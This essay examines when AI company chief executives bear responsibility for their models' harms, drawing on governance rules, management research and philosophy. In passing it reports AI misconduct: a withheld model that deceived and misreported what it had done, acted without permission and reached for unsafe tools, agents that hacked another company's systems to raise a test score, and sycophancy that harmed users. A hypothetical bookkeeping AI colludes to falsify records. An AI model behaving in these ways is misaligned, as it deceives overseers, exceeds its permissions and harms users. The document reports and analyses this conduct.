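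Control over the schedule is also different from control over what the model later did to users. Florida connects the rushed launch to GPT-4o's sycophancy and to several people whom it says the model harmed. But the preparedness team's evaluations covered catastrophic risks, and OpenAI still had no required test for sycophancy when it shipped the sycophantic update eleven months later. More time for the same evaluations would probably not have revealed the sycophancy, so *d*₁ in the formula above would have been close to *d*₀. The case for structural control over the sycophancy is stronger if staff wanted the extra time for broader tests of how the model might harm users. Florida alleges that they did, and their emails or test plans would be the best evidence.

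### Who may stop a launch

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions", including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or designee appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and provides the resources for safeguards. The chief executive or designee can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision.

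This is unusually good evidence of causal control because it sets out one person's authority before anything has gone wrong. A chief executive who delegates the decision keeps most of that control, since they can choose a different delegate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still referred readers to these rules. In August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the arrangement may have changed since.

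The rules cover less than "all final decisions" suggests, because they mainly concern severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through the process, but a routine update may not if it leaves the model's capabilities and conditions of use much the same. An update that only makes a chatbot more flattering could therefore skip the process. So the framework doesn't show that the chief executive made the decision about a trait like the one in the invented heart-medication case.

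The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, has its own power to halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. This is one of the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation, as listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Another condition, which also appears in the terms that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), requires directors of the for-profit company to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

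The value of such powers depends on whether anyone uses them. For Rosenbacke and colleagues, real control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and are accountable if they fail to do so. They regard the authority to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

By that standard, OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra deserves some credit. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but scrapped the release on 28 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks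 without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This decision contrasts with Florida's account of May 2024. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks and OpenAI's developer conference was the next day, but the company still held the model back because of how it behaved. It had measured deception and unauthorised action in time to act on the results, whereas in spring 2025 it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress.

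Holding back Astra 6.1 may have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers already had a recent model. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the same base model for further training. But thezvi thought Anthropic now had a clear edge among the most capable models, and Florida alleges that OpenAI moved a launch date in 2024 to avoid falling behind a rival.

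It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, and Altman described it on television as part of the normal course of business, but the reports attribute it to the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise uses "we" for holding models back, and under it the advisory group may review these decisions and the board committee may oversee them. If the April 2025 rules still applied, the final decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. In that case Altman deserves some credit for it, and he is also answerable for launches he could have stopped the same way but didn't.

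### Direct orders about behaviour

The Florida Attorney General also alleges that Altman "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit". If so, he has directly controlled much of the deployment environment. But the state gives no examples alongside the allegation, and a chief executive who approves a list of features may know little about how any of them behaves.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised on X for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. *The New York Times* reported that a new version came out the next day and named low fertility rates instead. The counterfactual test is fairly easy to apply here, because there is no sign that anyone was going to change the answer until Musk objected. A single answer is not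 a system characteristic, but a chief executive who can have an answer changed overnight probably also has considerable power over the product's general slant.

The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, comes from internal company documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit and Reuters reported on in January 2026. The state alleges that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversations. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that would switch the chatbots off, but managers had refused and called it Mark's decision. Meta replied that the state was cherry-picking documents to paint an inaccurate picture. The message is also second-hand, since it records what managers told staff about Zuckerberg. If it is accurate, he directly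 controlled a safeguard, though not necessarily how the chatbots talked.

### Who can overrule or remove the chief executive

Control over a model is a weaker reason to hold a chief executive responsible if someone else can overrule all of their decisions. The main frontier companies differ a good deal in how much power others have to overrule the chief executive.

| Company and leader | Who stands above the leader | Qualification |
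|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | The for-profit company's board, whose members the nonprofit appoints and can remove | The two boards had almost the same members in October 2025 |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | The board, most of whose members an independent trust elects | The trust cannot dismiss him directly |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet | Google's two founders can outvote Alphabet's other shareholders |
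| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | The board | Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect it |
| xAI: Elon Musk | The board of SpaceX, which now owns xAI | SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with Musk |

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, its chief executive, concluding that he had not been candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, hired him to lead a new AI project, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. He was reinstated five days after the dismissal, following what TIME describes as a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity.

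OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not keep him out when the employees and investors the company depended on wanted him back. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had sent the board memos criticising Altman. The Florida Attorney General quotes his later testimony that he had thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return. Support from employees and investors gives a chief executive more freedom than the company's charter suggests, but only while it lasts.

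A board also needs accurate information to overrule anyone. The state alleges that in December 2022 Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that when they asked for proof, they learned the panel had not approved some of them. Altman has described himself in general terms as "an honest and trustworthy business person". If the allegation is true, he had more control over that release than the formal rules implied, because the people who could have stopped it did not know they had a reason to.

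OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 kept the nonprofit formally in charge. Page Hedley, a former employee, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the power to replace the for-profit company's directors meant little while the same people sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Delaware Department of Justice did improve on this by requiring a second independent director within a year, but two directors cannot dismiss a chief executive without persuading others.

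Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot fire Amodei, the chief executive, directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Under the stock market listing plans that Anthropic filed in October 2026, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

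Amodei does not control that share. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* adds that a majority decides. Four of the seven can outvote Amodei and every public shareholder combined. But all seven are insiders, and one is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who also sits on the committee that deals with board nominations, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so nobody has tested the arrangement the way OpenAI's board tested its own.

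Hassabis has the most ordinary position of the five, since he runs part of a larger company and reports to Pichai. If Pichai ordered a launch, Hassabis could truthfully say so. Zuckerberg could not make a similar excuse, because the directors above him owe their seats to his votes. Shareholders who disagree with him have had little success. The Straits Times notes that Meta resisted activist investors over children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Musk's position is closer to Zuckerberg's than to Hassabis's. The harder a chief executive is to overrule, the less responsibility for a decision they can pass upwards, although even a powerful chief executive may not know about a particular flaw.

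### How much difference does the person make?

A chief executive with all these powers might still use them much as anyone else in the job would. Management researchers have tried to measure how much the individual matters, mostly by looking at company finances.

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Bertrand and Schoar followed about 500 top managers, not all of them chief executives, who had worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999. If company policies tend to shift in the same direction wherever a particular manager goes, the manager may be responsible. Some managers consistently bought more companies or took on more debt than others. Adding the managers' identities to statistical models that already allowed for lasting differences between companies explained about four percentage points more of the variation in corporate policies, on average.

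But boards choose their managers, and a board that wants acquisitions may hire someone known for making them. The policy then reflects the board's wishes as much as the manager's. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at chief executives who left for reasons unconnected with company strategy, such as death or illness. Company policies did not change unusually much after these departures, but they did after others, which suggests that boards often change the chief executive and the strategy together.

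*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) avoided the selection problem in another way, by using Danish hospital records to compare how companies performed while the same chief executive was well and while they were in hospital. Profitability and investment suffered during longer absences, and other senior executives' stays in hospital did not have similar effects. The chief executive mattered more in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff, and frontier AI companies fit both descriptions fairly well.

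Researchers also disagree about the size of the "CEO effect", the share of differences in company performance attributed to chief executives. Lieberson and O'Connor (1972) studied 167 large American companies over 20 years and attributed about 14.5% of the variation in profit margins to changes of leadership. Fitza (2014) argued that much of the effect in studies of this type could be luck. If luck varies independently from year to year with variance σ², its average over a chief executive's *n* years in the job still has variance σ²/*n*, so after four years a quarter of the variance due to luck would look like a difference between chief executives. Quigley and Graffin (2017) used another statistical method and found an effect well above chance, but Fitza disputed that result.

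None of these researchers measured anything like sycophancy, and profit is a poor proxy for it. A flattering chatbot may be more profitable, at least for a while, so a chief executive could raise profits by making the model worse. Profit also depends on factors outside the model, such as interest rates, customers and competitors. Bertrand and Schoar's results on company policies are somewhat more relevant, since launch dates and safety budgets are also company policies.

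The Danish study probably misses much of a chief executive's structural control. A chief executive who goes into hospital stops giving orders, but the launch date and the weights on the reward signals stay the same. Comparing the same company under successive chief executives would be more informative, but most frontier AI companies are young and still run by a founder. Altman's five-day absence from OpenAI in November 2023 was too short for the company to train a different model.

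## Is a chief executive excused when no one could predict the behaviour and many people took part?

A chief executive who could have stopped a launch might still be excused for the harm that follows because nobody could have known how the model would behave, or because many other people helped to build it.

A company sells an AI bookkeeper to small businesses. The product passes its tests, the chief executive approves the launch, and customers are happy for some months. Then a tax adviser notices that when two copies keep the books of firms that trade with each other, they alter both firms' records to make them match. One bakery has paid its supplier £9,000 for flour that never arrived. The company had tested only one copy at a time, and no researcher had reported or predicted anything like this, so it is an undescribed trait. About 200 people worked on the product.

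### The responsibility gap

The bakery's loss looks like a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems due although no person meets the usual conditions for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argued that when a machine acts on what it has learned for itself, its makers and operators can no longer predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in 2007, observing that a person who did what such a weapon might do would immediately face a war crimes charge. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) note in *Artificial agents*, Sparrow's argument suggests that we may have to do without such machines, whereas Matthias thought we could not, because some tasks are too complicated for conventional software.

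Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and since nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, there must be someone to blame. But this argument doesn't establish whether a given harm calls for blame. The bookkeeper's chief executive could accept every step and still insist that the bakery's loss was an accident.

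They therefore also look for earlier faults. A drunk driver may be too impaired to avoid a crash but is to blame for getting into the car. The earlier fault can also be someone else's. If a machine injures a factory worker because managers never put the safety measures in place, the operators have an excuse and the managers may not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call people in the managers' position "enablers". A chief executive is usually an enabler, since they are not present when a model misbehaves but decide much about the conditions in which it runs.

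Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to talk about *control gaps* instead of responsibility gaps. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that can't do this should at least behave as if it could, and it has a control gap when its actual control falls short of that standard. In practice, such a machine exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. Its enablers have a duty to close the gap. They are to blame for leaving it open even if nothing goes wrong, and they are indirectly to blame for anything that does.

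There are four ways to close a control gap. One is to make the machine a real moral agent, but nobody knows how to do that with an AI bookkeeper. More practically, the company could require a person to approve any change to a past entry, keep a log that lets customers reverse changes, or restrict the first release to a hundred firms. None of these three precautions requires anyone to foresee the trait. Likewise, OpenAI did not need to expect a message board in order to monitor what its agents were writing.

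If the company had taken all these precautions and the bakery had still lost money, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably compare the chief executive to a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes, and that comparison seems right. It is hard to say how much risk is acceptable, because nobody can put a probability on a trait that nobody has thought of. It would be fairer to ask whether the safeguards were reasonable for a product whose possible failures the company knew it could not list than to conclude, as is easy after a loss, that the risk was too high all along.

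The duty also falls on designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. Assigning it to the chief executive in particular requires a further argument, such as that only the chief executive could have ordered the smaller first release.

### Giving up control for gain

Gong (2025) argues in *Closing the Responsibility Gap* that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should fall primarily on people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. According to Gong, every supposed responsibility gap contains at least one such person.

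The bookkeeper's chief executive fits this description well. They could have kept the product in the laboratory, but they chose to release it and so gave up some control over what it would do. They presumably expected the company and their own shares to do well. Gong's test concerns the decision to give up control, not the behaviour that followed, so it makes no difference that nobody had described the trait.

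Many other people also fit the description. The engineers who gave the bookkeeper permission to edit old entries had shares in the company. The company's investors pressed for a launch. The bakery's owner voluntarily handed over the books and expected to save the cost of a human bookkeeper. The owner therefore meets both conditions, as the chief executive does, although the chief executive had far more control to give up and could have learned far more about the risks.

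The test can also miss people. Suppose a charity had released the same bookkeeper for free, under a director who stood to gain neither money nor reputation. The bakery would have lost the same £9,000, but the director would not meet the condition about personal benefit. If the satisfaction of doing good counts as a benefit, the director meets it, but so does almost anyone who acts on purpose. Whether profit is a ground for responsibility in its own right is a separate question, but it is a poor way to pick out one person from many without some measure of how much control each person gave up. The two conditions also apply equally to a chief executive who insisted on every reasonable safeguard and one who refused them all.

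### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He means answerability, which he thinks can be strict, meaning that a person can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault. It is enough that they caused or contributed to the harm and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what a reason requires, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver could not save the child, so he owes the parents an account of what happened. It can be as short as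 saying that he took every care and it was not enough.

The bookkeeper's chief executive is in a similar position. According to Kiener, executives have a duty to give safety and ethics enough weight that commercial goals don't override them. The launch contributed to the bakery's loss, so the owner can ask the chief executive how the company tested the product and why it thought the testing was enough. The chief executive has to answer, though a good answer may be that nobody had ever seen this behaviour before.

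David Shoemaker, another philosopher, rejects strict answerability. He holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgment, and he explicitly excludes the lorry driver. Launching a product is an exercise of judgment, so on either view the bakery's owner could ask the chief executive about the launch. The views differ only on whether the chief executive must also answer for the loss itself.

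The phrase "harm of that type" is a weak point in the account because, as with the exploding lamp in Edinburgh, the result depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Everyone at a bookkeeping company has a duty to guard against false entries, but perhaps nobody has a duty to guard against two copies conspiring to make their records agree. Kiener seems to favour broad descriptions, since he assumes that the driver could not have foreseen this accident and bases the driver's duty on the general risks of driving. On that approach, very few traits would be so novel that nobody would have to answer for them.

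It also means most of the 200 people who worked on the bookkeeper are answerable. Kiener sees this as a dilemma, because holding all of them to account is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He thinks people can help by publicly taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them to account.

There can be good reason to ask the chief executive first, even if they don't volunteer to answer. Kiener allows that people who bear more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it can be right to approach them before the others. Someone who could have stopped the launch on their own is a sensible person to start with, provided that the others are asked too.

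### Many hands

The chief executive's other excuse is that any of those 200 people could have suggested testing two copies together. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result.

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) argues that holding individuals responsible when many people took part is often easier than it looks, because people describe the outcome too generally. In April 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage as a whole, but particular supervisors ignored early warnings that key safety equipment might fail, and investigators could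 look for those supervisors. Likewise, there may be no individual who made GPT-4o sycophantic, but someone probably decided that no required test would cover sycophancy.

Some of the problem remains even after a thorough search for the people responsible. Thompson thinks that a great disaster can do more harm than all the individuals combined could reasonably be blamed for. The chief executive is not automatically to blame for the rest.

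For this reason Thompson focuses on the design of the organisation rather than the outcome. He argues that investigators should find out who did what, mainly so that the organisation can make specific people responsible for watching for structural faults and correcting them. If those people neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame next time. Redesigning a job also requires knowing what the person in it did and what else they could have done. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for refusing to judge individuals and blaming, among other things, a "failure of imagination".

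Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, goes further in saying who has this duty. Her main example is a car company deciding whether to use a cheaper ignition switch. Three engineers review the switch. One considers it unsafe and another has doubts, but company policy requires a single report, and the senior engineer writes it in the switch's favour. An executive relays the report to the board, which must defer to her and approves the switch by nine votes to one. The company later triples production without reconsidering the decision, and six drivers die.

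Nobody in the story decided to sell a dangerous car. Some philosophers would conclude that the company itself is to blame, as an agent distinct from its members. Miller objects that a company can't feel moral pressure, so some person still has to act on the blame. She also objects that spreading the blame across all the members is unfair to those who resisted or had no influence. Miller imagines the dissenting engineer protesting until the company demoted her, and it would be absurd to blame that engineer for the deaths.

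Miller instead blames those who set up an approval process with three reviewers, a majority vote and no room for dissent, and those who knowingly kept it going. She compares an organisation to a child, which cannot yet take proper moral care on its own. Members with enough knowledge and authority to shape the organisation's rules have *caretaker responsibility*, a duty to do what can reasonably be expected of them to make it respond to moral concerns. They usually chose to take on that authority, which makes the burden fairer.

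A decision that affects more people requires a higher standard of care. An individual can normally ignore a one-in-a-million risk. Across ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, the same risk would have meant 500 people harmed every week.

Caretaker responsibility suits chief executives, especially founders, because many of them created the process that later failed. In the bookkeeper case, it concerns how the company chose its tests. If staff could propose new tests and someone had time to look for failures the existing ones did not cover, the chief executive may have done enough. If a junior tester had thought of running two copies but had nobody to tell, the fault lies partly with whoever arranged the company that way. The chief executive would only need to have foreseen that staff would sometimes notice things managers had missed, not the trait itself.

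But a disaster can happen even when a caretaker has done everything reasonable. Miller accepts that the first plane crash from an unexpected combination of causes may be excusable. A second crash from the same combination, even at another airline, probably means that someone took too little care. A chief executive can therefore be excused for not foreseeing a trait only until someone has described it.

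### Measuring a person's part

Computer scientists have tried to put a number on how far one person among many is responsible. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act alone. Someone who did not cause the outcome at all scores 0.

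If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would first have to switch sides, making it 6–5, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the vote really was 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1. The same reasoning applies to different ways of approving a launch:

| Approval rule and what happened | Person | *k* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
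| A majority of 11 executives must approve, and all do | Each executive | 5 | 1/6 |
| The chief executive alone must approve, and does | Chief executive | 0 | 1 |
| The chief executive and a majority of a five-person committee must approve, and all do | Chief executive | 0 | 1 |
| The same rule and votes | Each committee member | 2 | 1/3 |
| The chief executive approves, and a majority of seven directors could reverse the decision, but none votes to | Each director | 3 | 1/4 |

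The scores can add up to more than 1, as they do in the 6–5 vote, where the total is 6. A chief executive whose approval was essential to the launch therefore scores 1, however many engineers were also essential. The score falls only if the launch could have gone ahead without that approval.

A separate measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to bear, given that knowledge. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows whose. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, adds that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know.

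For someone with the final say, unpredictability is a far better excuse than the number of people involved. In a simple launch decision, the degree of blame is *p*/(1 + *k*), where *p* is the probability that the person should have given to a harmful flaw. A chief executive who approves alone and should have seen a 30% risk scores 0.3. If 11 executives with the same information all approve, each scores 0.05. For a trait that nobody had described, *p* might be one in a thousand, and even a chief executive who decided alone would score only 0.001.

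These figures are less objective than they look. Halpern stresses that they depend on how one models the situation, and that there may be no single right model. The formula also lowers a person's score when someone else would have caused the same outcome. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock just before Billy's rock would have hit it, and she scores only 1/2. By the same logic, a chief executive could halve their score by appointing a deputy who would approve anything they refused, but surrounding oneself with compliant people should not reduce one's responsibility. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter morally.

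### How people assign responsibility

Ordinary judgments follow a similar pattern, with one addition. In November 2012, Bobby McDonald tied for a seat on a Kentucky city council with 669 votes after telling his wife not to bother voting. Her vote would have won him the seat, but nobody had expected it to matter. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, use the story to separate two things that people consider. *Pivotality* is how close someone came to making the difference, which they calculate with Chockler and Halpern's formula. *Criticality* is how necessary the person's contribution seemed beforehand:

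(chance of success if they do their part − chance of success if they don't) / chance of success if they do

If two people must both succeed, each has a criticality of 1. If only one needs to succeed, a person's criticality is 1/2 when the other has a 50% chance of success.

In one experiment, participants read the results of a hypothetical game show in which contestants had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. In some games every team member had to succeed, in some one was enough, and in others the rule was a mixture. Participants made 36 judgments of how responsible one player was for the team's result. Their ratings rose with both pivotality and criticality, each when the other was held constant. A model combining the two accounted for 81% of the variation.

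In a comparison especially relevant to chief executives, both players on a team failed. Participants held a player more responsible when the team had needed both to succeed than when one success would have been enough, even though the player could have won the game alone only in the second case.

The same two situations can arise in companies. Suppose fixing a flaw requires a tester to find it and the chief executive to delay the launch, but the tester misses it and the chief executive has already ruled out a delay. In another company, either of two executives could have stopped a launch alone, and neither did. If people judge companies as they judge game shows, they will hold the chief executive in the first company more responsible than either executive in the second, even though either of those two could have prevented the harm with one decision and the chief executive could not. People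 seem to respond strongly to the importance of someone's role, which may help explain why they direct their anger at the person at the top.

That people judge this way doesn't show that the person deserves the judgment. The participants were rating responsibility for winning or losing a game, where nobody was injured or ignored a warning. Lagnado and Gerstenberg also point out that criticality does not fully capture duty. People expect little of a parent known to be incompetent, but that parent owes the child just as much as any other parent would. Similarly, a chief executive known for ignoring safety staff owes users as much as any other chief executive does.

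### Making one leader the scapegoat

Blaming the chief executive for everything can protect others who were at fault. Thompson observes that when a political leader "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little and the search for other responsible people often stops. A chief executive's public apology could likewise satisfy the demand for a culprit before anyone has asked who wrote the tests, who read the results and who had the authority to act on them.

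Blaming everyone is no better. The majority of the commission on the 2007 financial crisis listed so many culprits that the minority complained, "When everything is important, nothing is." Thompson thinks both errors give people less reason to take care, because blame no longer depends on what they did.

A charge against a chief executive should therefore identify a decision they made and a better one they could have made. For example, OpenAI restarted its tests shortly before the Hugging Face breach. Nothing published so far establishes that Altman approved the restart or knew about the agents' earlier messages, so blaming him for it now would be unfair. It is reasonable to ask him why a warning from May had not reached the people who decided on the restart in July, and who was supposed to make sure it did.

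Replacing a chief executive may not change the answer to that last question. If the bookkeeping company dismisses its leader but keeps testing one copy at a time, the bakery's owner has little reason to feel safer. The successor would also have a weaker excuse than the dismissed leader, because the successor knows what can happen.

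## What did chief executives know, and when is ignorance no excuse?

The leader of the bookkeeping company had a good excuse because nobody had described what the product would do. More often, somebody has noticed something, and the excuse then depends on whether the chief executive heard about it and, if not, why.

### What a chief executive can see

In the heart-medication case, the woman could see only her own conversations with the chatbot, while an outside researcher could test the released version. The chief executive could ask for much more, including unreleased versions, the evaluations a model failed, the incident log, written warnings from staff and data on how millions of people use the product.

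In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) points out that a company planning a large training run already knows when it will start, how much computing power it will use, what it expects the model to be able to do and who will test it. Sharing these facts would take little effort, although some are commercially sensitive. Belfield also accepts that training produces surprises, so a company can learn some things only by observing the run.

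Outsiders see least when a company uses a model only internally. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may run their most advanced systems in-house for long periods without regulators being able to see them. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose unreleased model had broken into its systems.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks before and during training and to report publicly on how they did so. They could withhold information from the public if it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but they would share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for regulators. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, added duties to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the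 state. Despite these commitments and laws, staff warnings tend to come out through leaks and lawsuits.

All this gives a chief executive epistemic access. It doesn't show that they used it.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Accusations that a chief executive "knew" often combine three different claims: that the executive knew AI in general was dangerous, knew about a type of failure, such as flattery, and knew about a defect in the particular system they were releasing.

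The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman know ChatGPT's dangers but ignore them. The evidence includes a 2015 interview in which Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator. ChatGPT was released seven years later, so he could not have been describing a fault in it, whether or not he was joking.

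Most of the famous warnings are equally general. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) collects several. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2025 Musk put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Nobody could have predicted from these warnings that a chatbot was about to praise a woman for giving up her heart medication.

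Some of Altman's other remarks come closer to describing a type of failure. The complaint quotes a 2015 blog post about an AI that does not care about people either way and wipes them out in pursuit of some other goal. In 2023, asked why people should be nervous, he mentioned an AI that could hack into computer systems. Three years later, OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems while pursuing a test score. But Altman was talking about AI in general and did not discuss the security of a particular test environment.

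The state has better evidence in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In it, the company acknowledged that the model, like earlier ones, might respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes. So OpenAI knew of this type of failure. The Florida Attorney General infers that the defendants have known for years that their product advises users on dangerous acts. This inference needs further evidence about how later models behaved with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and about what Altman learned of it. In its general reply to Florida, OpenAI does not answer the charge.

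To know of a defect, a chief executive needs something like the staff warning in the invented case, which identified both the version and the fault before the launch. Expert testers gave a weaker warning in April 2025, when they said GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI did not say in its account whether Altman heard about it.

Treating general warnings as proof that a chief executive knew of a defect would also encourage chief executives to stay silent or sound optimistic. According to Pillay, Pichai said in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence. Both men could presumably get internal test results as easily as their more pessimistic rivals.

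A general warning does remove one excuse, however. Someone who has compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear war can't plausibly claim that it never occurred to them to check a new model carefully. Altman also told an audience in April 2025 that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". A company that expects to discover faults after release has a strong duty to watch for them.

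Courts have sometimes treated a failure to find out as negligence in itself. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. The crew missed a storm warning because the tug's owner had given them no reliable way to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried a receiver, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because one cost little compared with the lost cargo.

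### Culpable ignorance

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages the baby's eyesight. The doctor doesn't know about the danger only because he did not read the medical journal issue that described it. Smith calls this earlier failure a "benighting act". Philosophers use the term *tracing* for the general strategy of looking for an earlier fault that explains a person's ignorance and blaming the person for that fault.

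Suppose the chatbot company's chief executive had never seen the staff warning because the executive had cancelled the weekly safety briefing to save time. They could not have acted on a warning they had not received, but they could have kept the briefing. If they had instead replaced the briefing with a written report because the report was better, their ignorance would not have come from an earlier fault, even if the report missed the problem.

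Tracing blame back to an earlier choice leaves a puzzle about luck. Another doctor who skips the same issue of the journal but never treats a premature baby seems just as careless. Likewise, two chief executives who cancel the same briefing for the same bad reason have made the same mistake, but if only one of their chatbots injures someone, only that chief executive has an injured user to answer to.

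*Wilful blindness* is worse than carelessness because the person suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, and it found enough evidence of both. A chief executive who commissions a safety review but withholds the worst transcripts from the reviewers would be doing much the same.

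Organisations can avoid knowledge without anyone ordering it. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Critical safety problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. An AI company could do the same by running every required test but never adding one it expects its system to fail.

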